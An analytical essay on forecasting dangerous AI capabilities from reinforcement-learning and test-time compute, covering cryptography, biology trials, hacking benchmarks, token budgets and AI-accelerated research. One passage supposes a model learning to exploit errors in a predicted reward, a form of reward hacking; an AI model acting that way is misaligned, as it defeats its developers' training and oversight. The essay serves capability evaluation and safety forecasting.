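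On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind several newer encryption schemes. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the results came from unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes an algorithm for quantum computers that solves some of the problems behind two schemes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods. The US standards body NIST published both schemes in 2024, and they are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

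An attack can be asymptotically faster and still be useless in practice. Suppose an old attack takes $2^{n/10}$ steps on a key of size $n$, and a new one takes $n^{50}$. At $n = 1{,}000$, the old attack takes $2^{100}$ steps and the new one takes about $2^{498}$. The new attack becomes faster only when $n$ passes about 6,300.

Anthropic's result is of this kind. The company said its method is much slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three independent researchers said the method would take a quantum computer with at least $2^{1000}$ quantum bits, which would need far more atoms than the observable universe contains. A group of outside cryptographers expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether improvements could ever threaten the actual standards.

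Outsiders can examine this result because Anthropic published the papers. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the release includes a formal version of the main claims in Lean 4, a language in which a program can check proofs. RL can use this kind of check as a reward.

A second set of discoveries is much harder to assess. On 2 December, three US bodies responsible for cybersecurity (the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies concluded that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Their statement doesn't name the affected systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*).

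The NSA sounded more worried in a separate notice the same day. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The two descriptions are compatible because an adversary can store encrypted data today and decrypt it years later. A weakness that nobody can exploit yet may therefore still be a good reason to replace a system now. The NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin note that it didn't say in its guidance that anyone has broken them.

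OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The findings must therefore be different from the lattice result, which concerns two of those standards.

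The only evidence that these weaknesses exist is the word of two companies and three agencies, and their severity can't be judged without the details. Two days before the joint statement, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The joint statement doesn't contradict them, since a mathematical weakness can fall well short of a working attack. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) also describes rumours that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, an open problem with large implications for encryption. Neither the companies nor the agencies claimed that.

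AI models can probably now contribute to original research on cryptography. It is unknown how much of this ability comes from RL. Pachocki attributed OpenAI's mathematical results to a better base model, and that explanation could apply here too.

### Biology on paper and at the bench

In biology, a model can become much better at answering questions without making anyone better at laboratory work. RL can train question answering directly because many written questions have known answers. These include the questions on which o3 outscored expert virologists.

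Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's December 2025 conclusion that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding." One example is a genetic engineering design task, which AISI said might now take days instead of weeks. Design happens largely at a computer, so progress in design is weak evidence of whether a beginner could do the physical work.

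*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of actual laboratory work, with 153 novices who could use either language models or only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2% of the group with language models completed a whole sequence of laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

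If the groups were about equal in size, with about 76 people each, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. Even if language models doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of that size would detect the difference less than a third of the time. The result is therefore evidence against a very large benefit, such as most novices succeeding, but not against a doubling.

The models tested also date from around the time of o3, before most of the gains in agentic work, and there seems to be no published trial of the same kind with 2026 models. A newer model might notice a novice's mistake sooner or explain a step better, but it still couldn't do the physical work, or help much if the novice didn't know what to ask.

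Anthropic's safety rules separate two kinds of biological and chemical danger. The CB-1 threshold covers known weapons, and a model reaches it, roughly speaking, if it could significantly help people with only basic technical training. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could cause harm far beyond past catastrophes, and applies to help for groups with more expertise and resources.

RL on written questions is more relevant to CB-1, since much of the knowledge already exists and the model has to explain it well. CB-2 is harder to train for because a novel weapon has no known answer to grade against, and only an experiment could show whether an idea works. But an expert group already has laboratory skills, and a lack of those skills seems to be what stopped most of the novices. Better scientific reasoning alone could therefore be more dangerous when the user is an expert group.

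### Experiments as a source of reward

A developer could in principle give a model laboratory experiments to plan and reward it for the results. The main difficulty is time. Each training step in the standard set-up of Khatri and colleagues uses 768 attempts. If each attempt were a week-long experiment, 1,000 steps would take 19 years, even if a laboratory ran all 768 experiments in each step at once. The steps have to run one after another because each one updates the model that makes the next attempts.

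Money is a relatively small problem. If each experiment cost $50, an invented figure, the 768,000 attempts would cost about $38 million, or about 4% of the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on RL environments in a year.

Experiments are also noisy. A sound plan may fail because of a contaminated sample, and a flawed one may seem to work. The model then receives the wrong reward, so it needs more attempts to learn which decisions helped.

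Automated laboratories, where robots do the experiments, would ease some of these limits. They could run day and night, repeat a procedure more consistently than people and record results in a form a program can score. If they cut the cycle from a week to a day, the 1,000 steps would take under three years. But robots can't make cells grow faster, so they would help most with inherently short experiments.

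A developer might avoid waiting for experiments by training a second model to predict their results and using its predictions as the reward. The first model could then learn to exploit errors in those predictions, another form of reward hacking. The developer would still need real experiments to catch the errors, but far fewer than if it had to test every attempt.

The trial measured what novices could do by hand. If a model could send instructions to a robotic laboratory, their lack of hands-on skill would be less of an obstacle, and preventing misuse would depend more on the laboratory's checks on its customers and their orders.

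### AI research in tests and in practice

AI research counts as a hazardous capability because systems that improve their successors could bring the other dangers sooner. Much of the work resembles what developers already train models to do, and a program can check whether new code runs faster or a small model scores higher. Whether a research question was worth asking is harder to check automatically, and a large training run takes too long to repeat thousands of times.

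OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rating of High for AI self-improvement. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the recent acceleration in the company's capability index.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI agents can do. In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about tasks their own staff gave to AI models. He asks how long a task can be before the models' success rate falls below 80%.

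| Measure | Task length at 80% success | Benchmark-based estimate, compared with real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tasks | About 16 minutes, after Naam's adjustment | 33 times as long |
| Google's internal tasks | About 9 minutes | 41 times as long |

The benchmark-based estimates start from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR tested, task length doubled with every five points on the index. Multiplying Naam's ratios gives estimates of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's, whereas the companies' own records show minutes.

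In fairness to the models, Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools. He also acknowledges that METR never claimed its times would match a specialist's. METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. That would explain a large part of the gap but still leave a factor of three or four.

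He attributes the rest to benchmarks being made up of tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, which tend to be cleaner than real work. RL is biased toward the same kind of task because it also needs automatic marking. A model trained and tested on clean tasks may therefore look more capable than it will be at real work.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if task length in real work doubled every 4.2 months, as in METR's software trend, it would lag the benchmarks by about 21 months. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because task length at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied. This evidence covers only a few months at one company, and researchers may also have given the models harder work as they came to trust them.

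The 80% standard can also make a useful assistant look weak. Imagine a task that takes a researcher two hours. An agent completes it half the time, and the researcher needs ten minutes to check the result. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, her average time is

$$10 + 0.5 \times 120 = 70 \text{ minutes},$$

a saving of more than 40%. An agent far below Naam's threshold could thus still speed up research considerably, as long as people can check its work quickly. His figures are stronger evidence against agents working for weeks without supervision than against the acceleration that METR describes.

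### Where reinforcement learning is the best guide

Growth in RL compute predicts hacking ability better than it predicts other hazardous capabilities. Developers can train models on hacking directly, and ordinary coding training uses similar skills. Independent tests also show steep gains in hacking, which real incidents partly confirm. But this supports only a forecast that hacking ability will rise, because no public curve shows how much it rises with RL compute.

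RL scaling is next most useful for predicting progress in the engineering side of AI research, provided that forecasters heavily discount benchmark results when they estimate what agents will do unsupervised. More RL on mathematics makes further discoveries in cryptography more likely, but forecasters can't use it to predict which scheme will turn out to be weak, or when. Scores on written biology tests may well keep rising with RL on science questions, though GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed results show that a new generation may not bring a clear improvement. These scores are also a poor guide to how well models handle laboratory work.

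The properties that make a task easy to train also affect how dangerous an unreliable model is. If a hacking attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, and software could make them all within a day if the defenders didn't notice the failures. Ten laboratory attempts with the same odds would take 20 months if each took two months and they were done one after another.

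## Why steady gains can appear as sudden jumps

RL experiments mostly produce smooth curves, but results on hacking tests sometimes change abruptly. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, mentions hard challenges from Irregular on which models went from almost no successes to roughly 60%. The same models can show both patterns because a small gain in reliability can produce a large gain in completions on long tasks, and a larger token budget can let a model complete a task it previously couldn't, without further training.

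### A task of 32 steps

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. Its chance of finishing is $p^n$. For 32 steps, the length of AISI's range The Last Ones, this gives:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

On a task with 32 independent steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 98% to 99% adds 20 points to the completion rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in RL compute halves the failure rate per step. A model that starts with a failure rate of 20% then goes to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, and its chance of finishing the task rises from 0.08% to 3%, 19%, 44% and 67%.

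Small samples make the change look even sharper. If a model is 90% reliable per step, a tester who runs ten attempts has a 71% chance of seeing no successes. At 95% reliability, that chance falls to 12%. The tester may therefore conclude that the ability appeared suddenly between one generation of models and the next.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that the steps are independent and that the model can't recover from a mistake. Recovery changes the result most. If a model with 90% reliability per step detects each failure and gets one more independent try, its reliability per step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing the task rises from 3% to 72%. The retries add only about 10% to the number of attempted steps. Restarting the whole task is much less efficient, since ten complete attempts at 3% give a 29% chance of at least one success.

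A model that learns to notice and repair its errors can therefore show a sudden jump even if its first tries get no better. This skill helps most where a failed step has little consequence, as on AISI's early, undefended ranges. Against a real defender, a failed step might end the attack.

Retries don't help if the model lacks a necessary skill. If it gets each of 31 steps right 99% of the time but always fails one other, it never finishes the task, however often it tries. If training then raises its success rate on that step to 99%, the completion rate goes from zero to 72%, while average reliability per step rises only from 96% to 99%.

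### Mythos Preview and chains of vulnerabilities

Dwarkesh Patel attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking results to its ability to keep working long enough to combine several flaws in a program. He says earlier models could find individual flaws, but an attack may need five different flaws used together. He thinks any discontinuity probably came from "the combinatorial nature of cyberattacks" and not from an unusual increase in intelligence.

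The arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that succeeds at each of five parts half the time completes all five in 3% of attempts. At 80% per part, it completes them in 33%, about ten times as often. But Patel gives no success rates for the separate parts. Anthropic's pretraining loss had also fallen by the time of Mythos Preview, so the underlying model may have improved unusually fast. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test Mythos Preview and its predecessor on each part alone. If the gains on each part were ordinary, Patel would probably be right.

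### What larger token budgets revealed

A jump can also come from test-time compute, though until recently testers had little reason to expect one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a report on joint testing published in January 2026, examined agents that had up to 5 million tokens. It found that one model reached the limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in a hacking benchmark, but the vast majority of successes came before 2.5 million tokens. The failing agents seemed to be stuck, and more tokens would mostly not have helped them.

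AISI and Irregular found that this changed with models from November 2025 onwards, which could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gives the example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a danger threshold. Cost wasn't much of an obstacle, as runs at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and all cost less than $60.

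In June, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) published a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. When a model's work grew too long for it to process at once, a summary replaced the earlier part, a technique called compaction. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs they learned each time whether the answer was correct. The gains from exceeding the usual published budget differed greatly between the five benchmarks that did not test hacking.

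| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
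| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Testers already gave models large compute budgets for software work, which partly explains the small gains from increasing them. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet models still gained almost nothing from a much larger one. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Agents can do this when hacking, and all ten models tested on 71 narrow hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

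McFadyen and colleagues separated three ways in which newer models improved: solving tasks that earlier models couldn't, solving the same tasks more consistently, and solving them with fewer tokens. In hacking, newer models did all three, and the first two gains were larger on harder tasks. Larger gains on harder tasks are roughly what the chained-step arithmetic implies, since a hard task often has more steps where a model can fail.

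AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, reports that models solved around 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million would have seen no model complete it and might have concluded that none of them could carry out the attack.

### Human time and tokens

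AISI also found a rough rule for how many tokens a task needs. It took the cheapest successful run on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship follows a power law,

$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{a},$$

with $a$ between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between 5 and 10 times as many tokens.

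The exponent doesn't fit AISI's examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. An hour is 60 minutes, so the fitted law allows at most a 60-fold increase from the first example to the second, while the examples suggest an increase closer to a thousandfold. AISI says the underlying work is forthcoming, so outsiders can't yet see what explains the difference. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how well models do without writing out their reasoning, found a steeper relationship than the fitted law, in which a tenfold increase in human time corresponded to roughly 15 times as many reasoning tokens.

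The rule may be far off for any single task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with agents' token use on 500 software repairs and found only a modest relationship. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

Still, some relationship of this kind explains why a fixed token budget hides progress. The limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models have the most to gain on those tasks. AISI estimates that the best models' time horizon for hacking, at an 80% success rate, is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If tokens were the only constraint, 20 times as many should have made tasks at least 20 times as long feasible. The time horizon grew only sevenfold, so something else, presumably reliability, was also limiting the models.

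The token budget also affects how fast the field seems to progress. Over the year before July 2026, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. The faster figure deserves some caution. In May, the longest task in AISI's narrow suite took an expert 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the test. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

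### Improving beyond the compute used in training

These results don't show why newer models use large budgets better. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes between two possibilities. Suppose a model never used more than 100,000 tokens on a task during RL. One possibility is that extra tokens help it only up to about that number. The other, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, is that it keeps improving at a million tokens or even a billion.

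He defines the limit, $N$, as the amount of compute per task such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used no more than $N$. He doesn't use the training maximum because a single enormous rollout would raise it without teaching the model much. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope is the ratio of the actual gains beyond $N$ to the gains expected from extending the earlier curve. If a model scores 40% at $N$, and extending its earlier curve gives 60% at ten times $N$, an actual score of 50% there means a slope of 0.5.

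A developer that wants a model to carry out a 30-million-token attack has to train it on rollouts of about that length, which is slow and expensive, unless the model can extrapolate to tasks longer than those it was trained on. In that case, training on much shorter tasks could be enough, and a model might acquire a dangerous ability at lengths its developer never trained it on and perhaps never tested.

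Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 couldn't extrapolate, and that developers began to master the technique only in the year before his November 2026 essay, perhaps only in some domains. AISI's results fit this timing, but AISI compared token budgets with what testers usually allow, not with how many tokens the models used in training. Developers may have moved to longer training tasks, in which case the newer models are still working within the lengths they were trained on. As Tillman acknowledges, outsiders don't know how companies distribute training compute across tasks, so at present only the developers can test his hypothesis.

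There is also some evidence that very long runs don't work especially well. *When Agents Slow Down* tested the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex on four open-ended benchmarks. After the first few compactions, continuing helped the agents no more than independent fresh attempts would have. On a packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, three medium-length sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. Ord expects something similar when a chain of thought outgrows the model's context window, which is 1 million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) judges that for most tasks, returns on extra spending diminish faster for agents than for people, though it says this could change.

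Better ways of organising the work may postpone the slowdown. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including exploit development. Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks that included that comparison. The model was the same throughout, so tracking its training would not have predicted this gain.

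### What determines the date of a jump

RL compute might therefore predict a model's average reliability quite well but predict poorly when it will first complete a particular attack, because that date also depends on the length of the task, the success rate that counts as dangerous and the token budget.

The table shows how large these effects can be under the invented rule from earlier, that each tenfold increase in RL compute halves the failure rate per step. It also assumes, as before, that RL compute grows tenfold every 20 months. Its reference point is a 50% success rate on a 32-step task.

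| Task and standard | Failure rate per step that meets it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 32 steps, even chance of one success in ten attempts | 8.1% | 38 months earlier |
| 32 steps, success in half of attempts | 2.1% | Reference point |
| 32 steps, success in 80% of attempts | 0.7% | 32 months later |
| 128 steps, success in half of attempts | 0.5% | 40 months later |

All four dates come from the same smooth improvement, yet they span more than six years. Different users need different success rates. An attacker who can try repeatedly without being caught needs only one success, while a company that sells an automated security tester needs it to work nearly every time. A forecast that "models will be able to do this by 2028" therefore means little without a stated success rate.

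A larger token budget can move these dates without any change to the model. Ord's exchange rate gives RL compute half the slope of test-time compute, so going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would have the same effect as a 400-fold increase in RL compute, which would take more than four years at fourfold annual growth. Ord derived the rate from mathematics exams, so the figure may be badly wrong for hacking, but it illustrates how a well-funded attacker could reach a threshold long before a test with a small token budget shows that the model has crossed it. AI researcher Noam Brown argues in a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that developers' safety frameworks should use curves of performance against compute and allow for realistic high-compute use.

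Developers could make forecasts easier to check by plotting success against tokens for each saved version of a model during RL. The plots would show whether training raises the whole curve or mainly extends the range over which extra tokens help. AISI is working on ways to predict performance at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones. If these methods prove accurate, a rising curve at 5 million tokens could give some warning of a success at 50 million.

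### Jumps that come from the scoring

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and conclude that many of the jumps are artefacts. A pass-or-fail test gives zero both to a model that fails at the first step and to one that fails at the last. Much of the progress between those points therefore doesn't show in the score until a model passes, so it looks sudden.

Partial credit would reveal this effect. Under the simple formula with no recovery, a model with 90% reliability per step completes 8.7 of the 32 steps on average, and one with 95% completes 15.3. The average less than doubles, while the rate of finishing all 32 steps rises more than fivefold. Testers could score the same runs both ways over several generations of models, with the same token budget. If average steps rise steadily while completion rates jump, the jump comes from chaining steps together. If both jump, pass-or-fail scoring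 can't be the whole explanation.

AISI can make this comparison on The Last Ones because it records the steps completed. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, the average rose from 16 steps to 22, while full completions rose from none to 3 in 10 attempts. The change looks like solid progress when measured by steps but like a breakthrough when measured by completions. From those averages, the simple formula would have predicted completion rates of about 22% and 46%, both higher than the actual results. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance, but the later steps may also be harder than the early ones. If so, completing 22 of the 32 steps means getting through less than 69% of the difficulty, and the partial score is somewhat misleading too.

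Whether completions or partial scores matter more depends on how the harm occurs. An attacker who wants control of a whole network gains little from a run that stops at step 31, so when completions jump, the danger jumps too, even though the underlying skill grew gradually. If the attacker wants to steal data and can take some at every stage, the partial score is a better measure. The artefact argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a model's underlying ability changed suddenly, but it doesn't justify dismissing the new risk.

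Other scoring choices can produce a jump even when the model has not improved. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of up to 999 submissions was correct. On the five non-hacking benchmarks, this raised scores by 6 to 17 points compared with counting only the first submission. If a tester counted only the first submission for one model but any correct submission for the next, the second model would appear better by that amount even if the two were identical. For hacking, counting any success is reasonable, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

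Partial credit won't smooth out every jump, however. A smooth average may consist of many small, sudden changes that happen at different times. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) investigates this possibility for pretraining loss by following the error on individual tokens. If a hundred skills each go from absent to reliable at different points in training, their average rises by one point at a time. Most of these gains would go unnoticed. But if one of them is the only skill a model lacked for a 32-step attack, the attack becomes possible while the average barely moves, and only a separate test of that skill would show the change.

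## Whether training compute caused the faster progress of 2024 to 2026

The arithmetic of long tasks can explain why a model suddenly completes a particular attack, but not why models have also improved faster on broad averages of many tests. Epoch AI found that the best score any model had reached on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon shows a similar change, a 40% acceleration that Epoch AI dates to October 2024. People credit RL with the faster pace mainly because OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024.

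### How Epoch AI tested for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, predict progress on four measures. The measures are the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

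On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML was the exception: a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent RL at work under such tight limits. The measures on which progress did speed up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. This is what one would expect if RL caused the acceleration. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

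Epoch AI also warns that the term "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers did more RL, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more test-time compute. Comparing reasoning models with other models can't separate the effects of these changes.

In a later analysis, with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and non-reasoning models 6 points a year. The slower figure probably understates what developers could have achieved without RL, because they moved their best efforts to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI didn't train to reason, scored about 9 points higher than the first GPT-4o had nine months earlier, a pace of about 11 points a year.

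The date of the ECI break also seems early for reinforcement learning to be the cause, since April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model. The way the curve is fitted may partly explain the early date. If two fitted lines have to meet, the second must start climbing before a sudden jump to pass near the points after it. But there was also some real progress that spring. In Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, scores 132.3, about 5 points above April's GPT-4 Turbo, and it wasn't a reasoning model. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the gap could be smaller.

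### Different dates for OpenAI and Anthropic

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models broke from their trend only in late 2025. If so, both breaks could be the same one-time effect, which appeared when each company began using RL for reasoning on a large scale.

Epoch AI's scores for individual models support the first part of this argument. The rates in the table follow from those scores and the models' release dates.

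| Company | Period | ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 118.6 → 128.3 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o1 (December 2024) | 128.3 → 142.3 | 23 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 142.3 → 152.0 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | 119.2 → 134.1 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 134.1 → 146.4 | 13 |

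OpenAI's scores jumped when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's rate of improvement barely changed. Because the frontier is the best score from any company, a jump at the leading company looks like a jump across the whole field. The earliest scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, so rates of improvement calculated from them are approximate.

The second part of the argument is harder to support. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the break in late 2025. It scored 7.5 points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, released four months earlier, but Anthropic's best score then rose by only about 2 points in the next six months. That looks like a small one-time jump of its own. The late-2025 break could be the same effect again only if Anthropic had held back from large-scale RL until then, and it hasn't published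 the RL compute figures needed to check.

### A steeper slope or a single gain

RL compute could grow faster than the total training budget only while it was a small part of that budget. If that rapid growth produced the faster progress, progress should slow again when RL's share stops rising. Models would keep their gains but wouldn't get another boost of the same kind.

If the pace stays at 15 points a year, the best score will rise by 45 points in three years. If the pace returns to 8, the score will rise by 24. If task length doubles every five points, as in METR's tests, models could complete tasks about 500 times as long in the first case and about 28 times as long in the second. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest that both estimates would overstate progress on real work. Models would still cross danger thresholds at the slower pace, but less often.

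If scaling up RL gives each company a one-time gain, that also matters for forecasting who makes the next jump. A developer that hasn't yet done large-scale RL could still get the whole gain when it starts, even if progress at the leading companies has slowed.

OpenAI's record partly supports the view that the speedup was a one-time gain. On the AECI scores that Jared Kaplan published, its models gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3 (24 points a year) and 27 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra (17 a year). The pace fell but stayed well above the rate before reasoning models. RL may have kept producing good returns, or its contribution may have faded while better base models made up some of the difference.

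### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR offers a different explanation for the later break, based on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. According to the conclusions that thezvi quotes, it found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

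The estimate depends heavily on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models. thezvi thinks the internal models rule out the interpretation that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. He says the released models alone could be read that way.

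METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance, so that assistance would account for about 40% of the company's present progress.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and help other developers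 go faster. The redactions therefore removed the evidence that would best identify the cause.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and tokens, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It also contradicted Anthropic, saying the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These are reasons to take METR's judgement seriously, but its own researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

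### What the finding about compute rules out

Training compute can contribute a great deal to progress without causing progress to speed up. Suppose a model's score rises by $b$ points with each tenfold increase in compute $C$, and that better algorithms and data add another $A$ points a year. The pace of progress is then

$$\text{points a year} = b \times (\text{yearly growth in } \log_{10} C) + A.$$

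If compute grows fourfold a year, its base-10 logarithm grows by about 0.6 a year. With invented values of 10 for $b$ and 7 for $A$, compute adds 6 points a year and the total gain is 13. If AI assistance then raises $A$ to 19, the total gain nearly doubles to 25 points a year, although compute grows no faster than before. Compute still adds 6 of those points, and a developer that stopped increasing compute would lose them.

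Steady growth in total compute can also hide a rapid shift towards RL. If a company's total goes from 10 units to 40 in a year and RL's share goes from 5% to 50%, RL compute grows 40-fold, from 0.5 units to 20. METR's published statement is about total training compute, so it is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation. METR saw compute figures for separate kinds of training and may have used them to rule out such a shift, but the public version doesn't show whether the shift happened.

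METR says that factors other than AI assistance probably played a large role at the start of the acceleration, in late 2025. Large-scale RL could have been one of them. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's argument that a burst of hiring, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it has lasted.

That objection is reasonable for an improvement that arrives all at once, but weaker for a gradual increase in RL's share, which could raise the pace of progress for a year or more before the increase ended. Even Epoch AI, which forecast very fast growth, expected RL compute to take seven to eleven months to catch up with the largest training runs, and a slower increase at Anthropic would have taken longer.

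### The evidence that AI is speeding up research

AI-assisted research can explain Anthropic's acceleration but not OpenAI's jump to o1. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours at a time. OpenAI's jump came a year earlier, before any model could do that. Unlike AI assistance, nostalgebraist's explanation covers both breaks, but they may have had different causes.

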